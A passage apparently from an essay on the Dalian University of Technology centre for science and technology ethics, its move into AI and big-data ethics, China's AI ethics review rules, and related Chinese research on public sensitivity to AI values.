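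Dalian now has a second centre, which studies the ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI) of big data and AI. Wang Shuo traces ELSI research to the American human genome project of the 1990s. According to Dalian University of Technology, the older centre chairs two national committees, the science and technology ethics committee of the Chinese ethics society and the committee on the ethics of science, technology and engineering of the national society for dialectics of nature. The university does not say when the second centre opened or when these roles began, but the latter committee existed by the time of the Haikou launch, which it helped to organise. Chairing both committees gives Dalian a position in ethics and in the philosophy of science and technology, the two communities that do most of China's work in this field.

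The centre's two sides worked together on a provincial study of how Liaoning governs science and technology ethics. Li led a team that included Wang Qian, Yan Ping and Yu Xue from the philosophical side and the scientometrician Wang Xianwen. The university's project record lists 1 March 2022 as the start date, although approval came only on 2 August. The team finished on 30 November 2023, nearly nine months late. The university has published no findings with the record, so the study is so far good evidence only of the two sides' cooperation.

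### Why the centre turned to AI

The turn began before the national ethics rules of 2022 and 2023. Li's big data project dates from about 2017, and Wang Qian and Cao Xinyi published a paper on the value of heart-thinking in the age of AI in 2019. The plan of July 2017 is a more likely stimulus. The word "ethics" appears in it about fifteen times, and Hou dates the growth of Chinese AI ethics from it. Wang Shuo points to a second stimulus, the 2018 scandal over He Jiankui's gene-edited babies. Chinese core journals have published more than 590 papers a year on science and technology ethics since 2019, and published 1.48 times as many from 2019 to 2024 as in all earlier years combined.

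Existing research made the move to AI and digital ethics easier. In 2021, according to the university's publication list, Yan Ping published an interview with Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft that linked responsible innovation with AI ethics. But Li is named on the big data project, the book series and the study of algorithms, and his arrival was probably the main local cause of the move. His subject then gained funding and an audience because of national interest in it.

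The later rules increased the demand for people like him. In September 2021, a national committee issued *新一代人工智能伦理规范*, a set of ethical norms for AI. The Party and government issued general opinions on ethics governance in March 2022, according to the CAST-FDU Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future at Fudan University. Ten national bodies then issued *科技伦理审查办法（试行）*, the trial measures for ethics review, which took effect on 1 December 2023 and include "responsible innovation" among their aims.

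Under these measures, an institution whose AI research enters ethically sensitive areas must have a review committee of at least seven people, including specialists in ethics or law and members from outside. The committee checks, among other things, that algorithms are fair, transparent and controllable, and its decisions require a two-thirds vote of those present. Outside experts must then review some projects again, including systems that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous systems that make decisions where safety is at risk. An engineering university can hardly comply without ethicists, so the rules strengthened the centre's case for support, although they did not create its interest in AI.

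### Does the joint work answer Wang Shuo?

Wang Shuo argues that the field's growth has hidden its confusion. The term "science and technology ethics" is so broad that Dalian's work alone runs from research integrity to the port's accident pool to the social effects of algorithms. He accepts this breadth but wants researchers to say which part they mean. He also opposes making the field a separate discipline, and recalls that scholars tried and failed to do this for the science of science. Dalian's platform for strengthening science and technology ethics as a discipline leans towards the separation he opposes, although the centre's mixture of philosophers and scientometricians is close to the open field he prefers.

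His complaint about method dates back to at least 2005, when Li Lun wrote that the field had struggled to combine empirical and philosophical work, and that scientists dismissed it as missing the point while philosophers found it shallow. Dalian has since made some attempts to combine the two. The company scores and the port studies dealt with actual organisations, and the provincial study had a team suited to empirical work. Yu Xue has also joined management scholars on a project about regulating the AI industry, which the university lists as in progress.

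In the AI papers, Wang Qian says that people are losing the ability to think with the heart, and Li and Liu say that algorithms are changing what people want. Researchers could test both claims by following the same users for several years. Neither article includes such a test.

In *Analysis on Measurement of Value Sensitivity with Artificial Intelligence Among Public*, Zhang, Zhou and Zheng of Southeast University in Nanjing measured how readily people notice the ethical side of AI. Their statistical model estimates this sensitivity, which cannot be observed directly, from several measured indicators and includes traits such as age that may influence it. People were most sensitive to transparency, followed by fair algorithms, protection of jobs and responsibility for harm, and paid little attention to information security or ecological damage. Sensitivity differed significantly with age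 and education, but not with sex or occupation. Wang and Zhang Wei, who also write about value-sensitive features of AI, say that these are hard to identify and advise careful personal observation.
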